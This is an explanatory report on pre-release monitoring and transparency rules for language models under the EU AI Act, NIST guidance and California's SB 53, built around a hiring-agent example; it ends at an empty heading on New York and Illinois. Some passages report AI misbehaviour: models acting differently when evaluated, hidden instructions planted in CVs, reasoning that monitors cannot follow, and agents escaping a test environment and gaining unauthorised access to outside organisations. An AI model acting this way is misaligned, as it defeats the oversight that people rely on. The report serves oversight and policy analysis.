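# Monitoring and transparency requirements for language models before and after release

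## What it means to require monitoring and transparency before release

Monitoring and transparency requirements are rules that let a company release a language model, or a product that contains one, only if somebody can record and watch what it does in use and the company has documented its abilities, limits and risks. Legislators write some of these rules, customers put others into contracts, and the companies that train models adopt some for themselves. A release condition is any such requirement that a company must meet before it makes a model or system available to users.

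A company that has to meet a monitoring requirement before release has no use of the model to monitor yet. It can only show that it will be able to see what happens after release and that someone will have the authority to act on it.

### Models, systems and the two companies

A model is the trained network by itself, while a system is the product around it, including its instructions, tools and data. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction in recital 97, an explanatory passage at the head of the law (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to the recital, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems themselves.

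The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is a deployer. EU law also uses the term "provider". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as one that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. "Putting into service" includes supply for the company's own use, so a firm that never sells its software can still be a provider.

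In an invented example, a developer hosts a large model on its own servers and sells access through an interface. A second company uses the model to build an agent, a system in which the model takes actions with tools as well as writing text. The agent screens job applications in 40,000 sessions a day. Each session takes ten steps, such as opening a CV, looking up the vacancy or asking the model for an assessment, so somebody could record 400,000 steps a day.

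In EU terms, the developer is the provider of the model and the second company is the provider of the system. The second company is also a deployer if it screens its own applicants with the agent. An employer that only buys the agent may count as a provider too. The draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a note that a deployer can be considered a provider in certain circumstances.

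The developer controls the model's general capabilities for every customer, so it has the duties that come with a powerful general model. The second company has the duties that come with hiring, because it decided to use the model to judge job applicants and holds the instructions, the tools and the applicants' files.

### Logs, traces and monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a log as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. For an AI system, the useful kind is one that the system writes automatically, with a timestamp on every entry. Such a log records, for example, which file an agent opened, what text it then sent to the model, and what answer it received.

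Single entries explain little on their own, so they are linked into a trace, which shows one task from request to result, including the use of tools. In Google Cloud's tracing service, each operation becomes a "span", and all the spans from one request share a trace ID, which travels with the request between services. In OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for the same job, the mechanism that lets software match up the spans is called "context propagation". This matters in the hiring example because some of the ten steps run on the second company's servers and others on the developer's. Without a shared ID, each company has only a partial record, and neither can easily show how an applicant came to receive a low score.

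Monitoring means examining how a system behaves in use, either as it happens or afterwards, to detect problems and act on them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) defines it more loosely as any type of measurement after a system goes into operation, which would include a weekly chart of response times. The AI Act's "post-market monitoring" is closer to the stricter definition, since providers collect and review experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Under the stricter definition, a company that logs every trace but never examines any of them is not monitoring.

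### Transparency to whom

"Transparency" is equally vague unless one specifies who receives the information. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) sorts items of information by their relevance to the objectives of different stakeholders. Release conditions involve four audiences that should be kept distinct.

Regulators need enough detail to check a company's claims, which can include technical files, incident reports and sometimes logs, usually shared in confidence. Deployers need to know what a system is for and how to use it properly, information the AI Act calls "instructions for use". Users need to know that they are dealing with an AI system and how far to trust it. The public, including researchers and journalists, mostly has to rely on what developers choose or are required to publish, such as a system card,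 which describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards.

A company can serve one audience well and another badly. The developer in the example might publish a long system card and still tell the second company nothing about how the model performs on CVs. The job applicant does not fit neatly into any of the four groups, because the recruiter is the user and the system affects the applicant, who may never see it.

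More disclosure is also not always better. The hiring agent's logs contain people's employment histories, and Pratt and Tanjaya point out in a Partnership on AI paper, cited by Rao and colleagues, that companies cannot legally share personal data in activity logs without consent. Some traces should not be published, even though a regulator may have good reason to see them.

### Why tests before release are not enough

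Developers now routinely test models before release, and the tests are valuable, but they have limits that more effort does not remove. A language model can give different outputs to the same input, so a test only samples its behaviour. Suppose that once in 10,000 sessions the hiring agent attaches one applicant's assessment to another applicant's file. A test of 1,000 independent sessions would miss the fault about nine times in ten, since (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90. At 40,000 sessions a day, the fault would occur about four times a day in use. Even if the test found no failures in 1,000 sessions, it would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 120 failures a day.

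That arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes that test sessions resemble real ones, in which nobody controls what people do. Rao and colleagues list problems that came to light only after deployment, including flattering answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a chatbot's wrong advice to an airline passenger, for which the airline was liable. They also cite 2025 work by Needham and colleagues, which found that models can tell when they are being evaluated. Such models may behave differently during tests, though the finding doesn't prove that they do.

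Systems also change after the test. The developer may update the hosted model, and the hiring agent will behave differently even though the second company has not changed its own code. Applicants change as well, for instance once they learn what wording the agent rewards. EU law covers part of this problem under the term "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

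A stronger result than any of these applies to deliberate attacks. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, which is text written to make a model break its rules. Vassilev extends the reasoning of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of axioms leaves gaps and that adding axioms to fill them leaves new ones. The proof shows that a successful attack always exists but gives no method for finding one, so it does not show that any particular guardrail is weak. Vassilev advises developers to keep searching for attacks, update the guardrails against each new one, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, until breaking the system takes more resources than attackers have.

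Monitoring is not a substitute for testing, because it finds a fault only after the fault has affected somebody, and a wrongly rejected applicant may never hear of it. Rule-makers ask for monitoring before release rather than later because nobody can record a session afterwards if the system failed to log it. The moment of release matters even more for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One participant in NIST's workshops called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

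### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, which the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in March 2026, is the fullest official survey of what monitoring involves and where it falls short. Rao and colleagues drew on three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and one for the NIST AI Consortium. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, which adds up to 216, although they put the total at over 250. They also reviewed 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

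They arrived at six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table applies each to the hiring agent.

| Category | Question | In the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do its scores still match the job requirements after a model update? |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do sessions fail or stall at busy hours? |
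| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do recruiters check the scores or simply accept them? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Do some CVs contain hidden instructions to the model? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Does each session leave the records that the law demands? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Are the same people being shut out by many employers at once? |

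Participants' comments covered human factors proportionally more than the papers did, while the papers covered security more. Both included comparatively little on operations and compliance. For compliance, the difficulty was mostly in deciding what to monitor, whereas people who monitored functionality wanted better methods.

The lack of trusted guidelines or standards is the gap most relevant to release conditions. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," and another did not know what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. A rule that requires "appropriate monitoring" therefore leaves a company to decide much of what to monitor, how to do it, and how to respond to anomalies.

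Information is also split between companies. Rao and colleagues quote the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which notes that developers do not know how customers use their models unless the deployer monitors that use and tells them. Participants described difficulty logging across distributed infrastructure and said that many organisations do not monitor for violations of their own terms of service. The two companies in the example would face both problems.

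It is also hard to know what a correct answer would have been, because reliable reference data are often late, costly or missing. In hiring they may never exist, since nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Human reviewers cannot make up for the missing data at this scale, because reading every session, at five minutes each, would occupy more than 400 people full time. Automated monitors help, but NIST also lists detecting deceptive behaviour as a difficulty, because a model may act differently when it detects that it is being observed.

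AI 800-4 records what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how common each problem is. Its two smaller workshops were by invitation, and its quotations come from notes, not recordings. Part of it is also out of date. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international and European standards on AI system logging were both unfinished, with the international one in final draft and the European one out for comment. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, testing the monitors themselves and keeping evidence. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers.

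The workshops' question "Who should do monitoring?" still has no general answer. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a later workshop on incidents involving "super intelligence", lists dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

### The forms a release condition takes

Two companies that promise identical monitoring may face very different consequences for failing to deliver it, depending on where the requirement comes from.

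The strictest common form is a law that keeps noncompliant systems off the market. Under Recital 46 of the AI Act (*AI Act — Table of Contents*), companies should place high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, on the market, put them into service or use them only if they comply with mandatory requirements. The amending act of July 2026 postponed these duties by 16 months for hiring and other listed uses, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. National market surveillance authorities enforce the law. A withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall returns a system that people already have to the provider, takes it out of service or disables it.

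A duty to publish is lighter. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report at or before deployment, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. This duty covers only the report, so a developer that frankly reports poor test results has complied and may still release the model. Any pressure to hold the model back has to come from the report's readers.

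Official approval puts the burden on the company or agency, which must wait until an authority agrees. China requires a form of approval for many generative AI services offered to the public. EU law has a narrow example that concerns use rather than release. Police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority to identify people in public places by live biometric scanning. In an urgent case they may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The approving body is also the first enforcer, because it can refuse authorisation. The bar on high-risk systems often works without official approval, because the provider carries out the assessment itself and an authority reviews it only later, if at all.

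Contracts and purchasing terms bind only the parties to them. The second company could refuse to buy access to the model unless the developer supplies trace IDs and advance notice of updates, and an employer could demand the same of the second company. Public buyers can do this on a large scale. Rao and colleagues note that a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, refers to continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies, and an agency that has to monitor a system has good reason to require the vendor's cooperation in the purchase contract. If a party breaks such a term, the injured party can withhold payment, end the contract or go to court. A job applicant usually has no standing to enforce a contract between two companies, even if the applicant has a lot at stake. The developer's terms of service are also a contract, but they protect nobody unless the developer checks whether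 customers follow them.

Finally, a developer may set its own rule, such as not releasing a model until a monitor catches a given share of harmful test cases. Such rules can be more specific than any statute, and a developer can adopt one in weeks. But the developer's own management or board enforces the rule and can usually rewrite it when a release is late. Outsiders can hold the developer to the rule only if it is public, and can enforce it legally only if a contract or statute makes it binding, as SB 53 does for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish.

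## European Union requirements

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties for a product like the hiring agent between the system's seller and the model's developer. The seller must show before release that it can log and monitor the system. The developer must document the model and, if it is among the most capable, report on its risks to the European Commission. The developer's duties already apply. The seller's duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union nine days before that date, moved them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and other listed uses.

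### Classifying the system

The second company must first determine whether its agent is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include recruitment tasks such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs into a standard form. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The hiring agent scores applicants on their employment histories, which is profiling, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

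A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and enter the system in an EU database. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, shortens the entry but keeps both duties.

### Technical documentation

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before placing the system on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include the system's intended purpose, its architecture, any pre-trained models from other companies, signed and dated test reports, the arrangements for human oversight, and the system's accuracy for the groups of people it will be used on. A provider that builds on another company's model can write most of this from its own files, but it depends on the model's developer to disclose how the model was trained.

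Smaller companies may use a simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to "small mid-caps". *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, defines these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. The form reduces paperwork, but even a start-up must demonstrate that its system complies.

### Logs with a purpose but no format

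Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events over its whole lifetime. The provider has to choose the events by their relevance to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- supporting the provider's monitoring after release;
- allowing deployers to monitor the system in operation.

The article does not specify a log format, a level of detail, or how to protect entries against alteration. It lists required fields only for remote biometric identification systems, not for others such as hiring tools. Logs for the biometric systems must show at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but the logging standard was still a draft in June.

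A provider therefore has to work out which events it must log to serve each purpose. If the second company logged only final scores, it could not tell whether a hidden instruction in a CV had changed one of them, and it would struggle to show that its logs can be used to identify risks. It would also need to record which version of the model answered, because an update by the developer could amount to a substantial modification. It is unclear whether the company must keep the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Article 12 does not mention reasoning, but a passage in which the agent marks an applicant down for her age would clearly be relevant to risk.

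### Instructions to deployers, and who keeps the logs

Article 13 also requires the provider to write instructions for use. These cover the system's accuracy and known limitations, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and human oversight measures. Where relevant, they also explain how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

Article 26 requires an employer to monitor the agent on the basis of the provider's instructions. If those instructions mention only response times, an employer can follow them without ever checking which applicants the agent rejects. An employer that has reason to think the agent presents a risk must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend its use. In all cases, the employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them.

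Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an authority investigating an old complaint may find a full description of the logging system after the logs themselves have been deleted.

Neither article covers the developer's servers. Article 19 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the developer provides only a model. If the developer's records are the only evidence of what the model received and returned, the second company needs a contract that gives it access to them.

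Article 27 also requires deployers that are public bodies, and certain private ones, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. A city council that used the hiring agent would have to do this, but an ordinary private employer usually would not. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

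### The monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether the system still complies. The data can come from deployers or other sources. For the hiring agent, employers hold much of the important information, such as whether a recruiter overruled a score and how a new employee performed. The second company cannot monitor these things unless its sales contracts oblige customers to share that information.

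The provider sets out how it will monitor the system after release in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Without a plan, the documentation is incomplete and the provider cannot properly declare that the system complies, so the plan must be in place before release.

The original Act required the Commission to impose a template for the plan. The amended text on EUR-Lex replaces this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, partly to give providers flexibility, according to its recitals. Even if the Commission meets that deadline, providers of hiring tools will have only three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

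Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks but sets no numerical requirements. The provider decides how many of the 40,000 daily sessions to examine, what share of harmful cases its monitor should catch, and who can switch the agent off. Two providers could therefore comply with very different plans. If monitoring uncovers a serious incident, which can include a breach of anti-discrimination law, Article 73 requires the provider to report it by a set deadline.

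### The assessment that opens the market

Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that its system meets the high-risk requirements. For hiring tools, Article 43 requires an internal check, with no outside body involved. The second company verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system. It may sell the agent in the EU only after completing these steps. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's own procedure, which often involves an independent assessor.

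Nobody outside the company has to read the monitoring plan before release, so the quality of the self-assessment depends a good deal on how likely an authority is to demand the documentation and logs afterwards.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change foreseen in the first assessment is not considered substantial. The second company therefore has good reason to describe in its first assessment the model updates it expects and the tests it will run on each. Otherwise, an unannounced update from the developer could leave it selling a system it has never assessed.

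### What the developer owes the second company

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The developer in the example must provide its evaluation results on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The information it must give the second company is less detailed. It covers matters such as the model's intended tasks, input formats, licence and technical requirements, and need not include any test on CVs.

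Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing. Neither article has a counterpart to Article 12, so a developer can have extensive duties to assess risk without an express duty to log each call to its model.

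A contract will have to fill much of this gap. Under the amended Article 25, the supplier of a model for a high-risk system and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully. The second company could use this requirement to obtain shared trace IDs, version numbers and notice of updates. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the amendment expressly covers AI models and allows fines for breaches. It exempts openly licensed tools and components, but not general-purpose models. The article takes effect with the other high-risk duties in December 2027. Until then, the second company must rely on its bargaining power to obtain these terms.

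### The Code of Practice and the model report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out specific steps for complying with Articles 53 and 55. Signing is voluntary. Developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, although it creates no presumption of conformity, according to the recitals of the amending regulation. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

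The transparency chapter includes a model documentation form that covers the model's architecture, distribution methods and training data, as well as the computing power and energy used in training. Each item on the form is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess risks, the levels at which it will consider them unacceptable, and the safeguards it will need as a model approaches those levels. It then gives the AI Office a report on each model by the time that model reaches the market. If the signatory acts in good faith and supplies an interim report, it can send the full report up to 15 business days later.

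The developer explains in the model report why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It also describes the evaluations, the safeguards and the safeguards' limits. The Code lists monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards, so a developer that relies on a monitor has to explain the monitor's limits. The developer must also disclose developments that affect how well safeguards work, and the Code's example is a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. A developer should therefore tell the AI Office at release if the new model reasons in a form that its monitor can no longer follow.

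Signatories continue to monitor their models after release. The Code suggests using user feedback, bug bounties, incident forms and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. It also calls for free access for independent evaluators, generally including the chain of thought. Signatories update the report when its justification weakens, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

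The Code sets no detection rate, and the developer does not have to wait for the AI Office's answer before releasing the model. The second company may not see the report. Signatories publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

In August 2025, the Commission named the Code's first signatories, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

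### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a model developer that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 providers received them, according to the blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on TIC's en la Web. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers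 and for companies that build on other developers' models. These companies can use their channel if a supplier withholds documentation.

Two incidents during the summer made the requests urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

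Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. By late November, the Commission was also asking the companies about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor, according to the news outlet Rapporteur, as cited by Uuk. The model report should already contain similar information.

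Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed. Article 2(8), in the text published by Osborne Clarke, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers read this as exempting the companies' tests. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape from a laboratory does not fit that phrase well. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. If the lawyers are right, the monitoring rules barely apply to a model before its release, when its developer knows least about it.

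The steps reported so far are requests and questions. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups urge the Commission to go further where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also call for the capacity to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

The AI Office has narrower powers over finished systems. It supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. If the developer launched its own hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise it and could order the developer to retain data. The second company's agent comes under a national authority. Draft rules from October would let six kinds of investigative step restart the AI Office's five-year limitation period, up to a maximum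 of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). A provider that deletes its logs after the minimum six months could have to defend itself without them long afterwards.

### The dates in force

The dates below come from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and the amended Articles 111 and 113, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the consolidated text.

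| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, first prohibited practices, AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | Amending regulation in force |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market in August |
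| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on the monitoring plan |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The post-market monitoring and incident reporting requirements in Articles 72 and 73 formally already apply to every kind of high-risk system. Under the consolidated Article 113, the whole Act applies from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. The tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *European Union*, also gives 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products, a date that appears to contradict the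 table.

Articles 72 and 73 have almost nothing to apply to, however. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1, and the requirements against which a provider would monitor are in the postponed Section 2. Article 111 supports this reading, since it brings systems released before the new dates under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. The legislators seem to have read it the same way. When they moved machinery to separate rules, they asked for equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 by 2 August 2028, a date chosen, according to the recital on EUR-Lex, to align with the other high-risk rules.

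The monitoring duties are best read as taking practical effect on 2 December 2027 for the hiring agent and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, although no provision states this outright. The European Commission announced that incident reporting would apply from August 2026, but that was before the amendment, when the rules for hiring tools were due to start on the same day.

### The dispute over the delay

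The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because the means of complying were not ready. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, standards, guidance and national authorities were not in place on time, and keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly. The evidence largely supports this. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025, but a year later FPF listed only eight countries whose contact points the Commission had published, three of them provisionally.

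Under the original proposal, the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the current dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which lets companies plan but may require them to comply before the standards are finished.

In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions called on the Commission to halt its wider package of digital reforms, which they regarded as a rollback of fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of simplification but were concerned about the postponement, and in January 2026 they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. At 40,000 sessions a day, the hiring agent would process about 19 million sessions in the 16 extra months. Data protection and equality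 law would still protect applicants during that time, but the AI Act would not yet require anyone to log how the agent scored them.

For some systems the delay is much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, as are later units of the same type and model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in 2030. Providers therefore have an incentive to release early and change little. The second company may find it hard to benefit, because its agent runs on a hosted model that the developer keeps updating, and a large enough update could end the exemption. It is unclear how large a change would end the exemption, and a provider that wants to claim it will need records of every change.

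The Commission's case for delay is stronger for conformity assessment than for logging. A provider can't easily assess conformity without standards or, for certain products, an approved assessor, but it needs neither to record which model version scored an applicant and keep that record for six months. Legislators could have let the logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) begin on time, though some logs would later have turned out not to match the standard.

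## United States requirements

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Congress has debated rules for the most powerful models but hasn't passed any, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. These state laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report on each new model at release. They don't require anyone to log sessions, and they don't mention hiring. In the example, they affect what the developer must disclose publicly about its model, but they place no duties on the second company.

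### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047 (2024), was stricter than its current law, SB 53. It would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for another approach. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles based on "trust but verify", and legislators wrote SB 53 to put its recommendations into law. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

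### Whom SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The most demanding duties fall on large developers, according to the National Law Review.

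Whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power it uses or intends to use itself. The second company could fine-tune the developer's model on thousands of old CVs without becoming a frontier developer.

Both thresholds leave gaps. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue does not count as a large developer. A developer that trains more efficiently can match its rivals' models with fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case SB 53 requires no report on the model.

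Updating the legal definition of a frontier model is difficult too. Michelle Lopes Maldonado points out in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that too broad a definition would put unnecessary rules on relatively benign models. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026. The department must consider whether a company can apply a definition before it starts training a model, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first criterion counts against any test based on capabilities, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it.

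### The published framework

A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

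- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A hiring agent that rejected every applicant over 50 could do a great deal of harm without coming anywhere near this definition.

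The codified text, published by Public.Law as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists ten topics for the framework. The developer has to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, its safeguards, how it reviews them before a release, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Monitoring is clearly relevant to the last two, but the developer decides what monitoring to do, if any.

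Developers must review the framework at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. On its face, this would let a developer weaken a safeguard, release a model under the weaker rule the next day, and explain the change almost a month later.

### The report at release

The transparency report is the duty most like a release condition. It covers new and substantially modified frontier models, and a system card with the same contents meets the requirement.

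A smaller frontier developer's report only has to give the company's website, a way for people to contact the company, the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. It does not have to cover safety tests. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

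The second company could learn from the report whether the developer restricts the use of its model in hiring, but not how well the model reads CVs. The company has no right to see the report in advance, so its agent could be running on the new model before anyone there has read about the risks. An update requires a new report only if it is a substantial modification, and a large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether an update qualifies.

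### Redactions and internal use

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can see that a passage about safeguards is missing but can't judge whether the developer was right to remove it. The law does not require the developer to send the full version to the state.

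Under SB 53, using a model inside the company does not count as deploying it, so a developer can run a new model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. A large developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so the public has only the framework's general description of how the developer manages such risks.

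### Penalties without a pass mark

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine for model developers is at least 3%. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

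The attorney general has to find out about a violation before acting on it. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and by requiring large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. Such an employee may be the only person who can notice that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run.

California's SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, no minimum set of tests and no minimum detection rate for monitors, and it requires no official approval. It leaves the standard for release to the developer's own framework. If a developer's tests showed that its new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, SB 53 would still allow the release unless that framework ruled it out.

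### New York and Illinois

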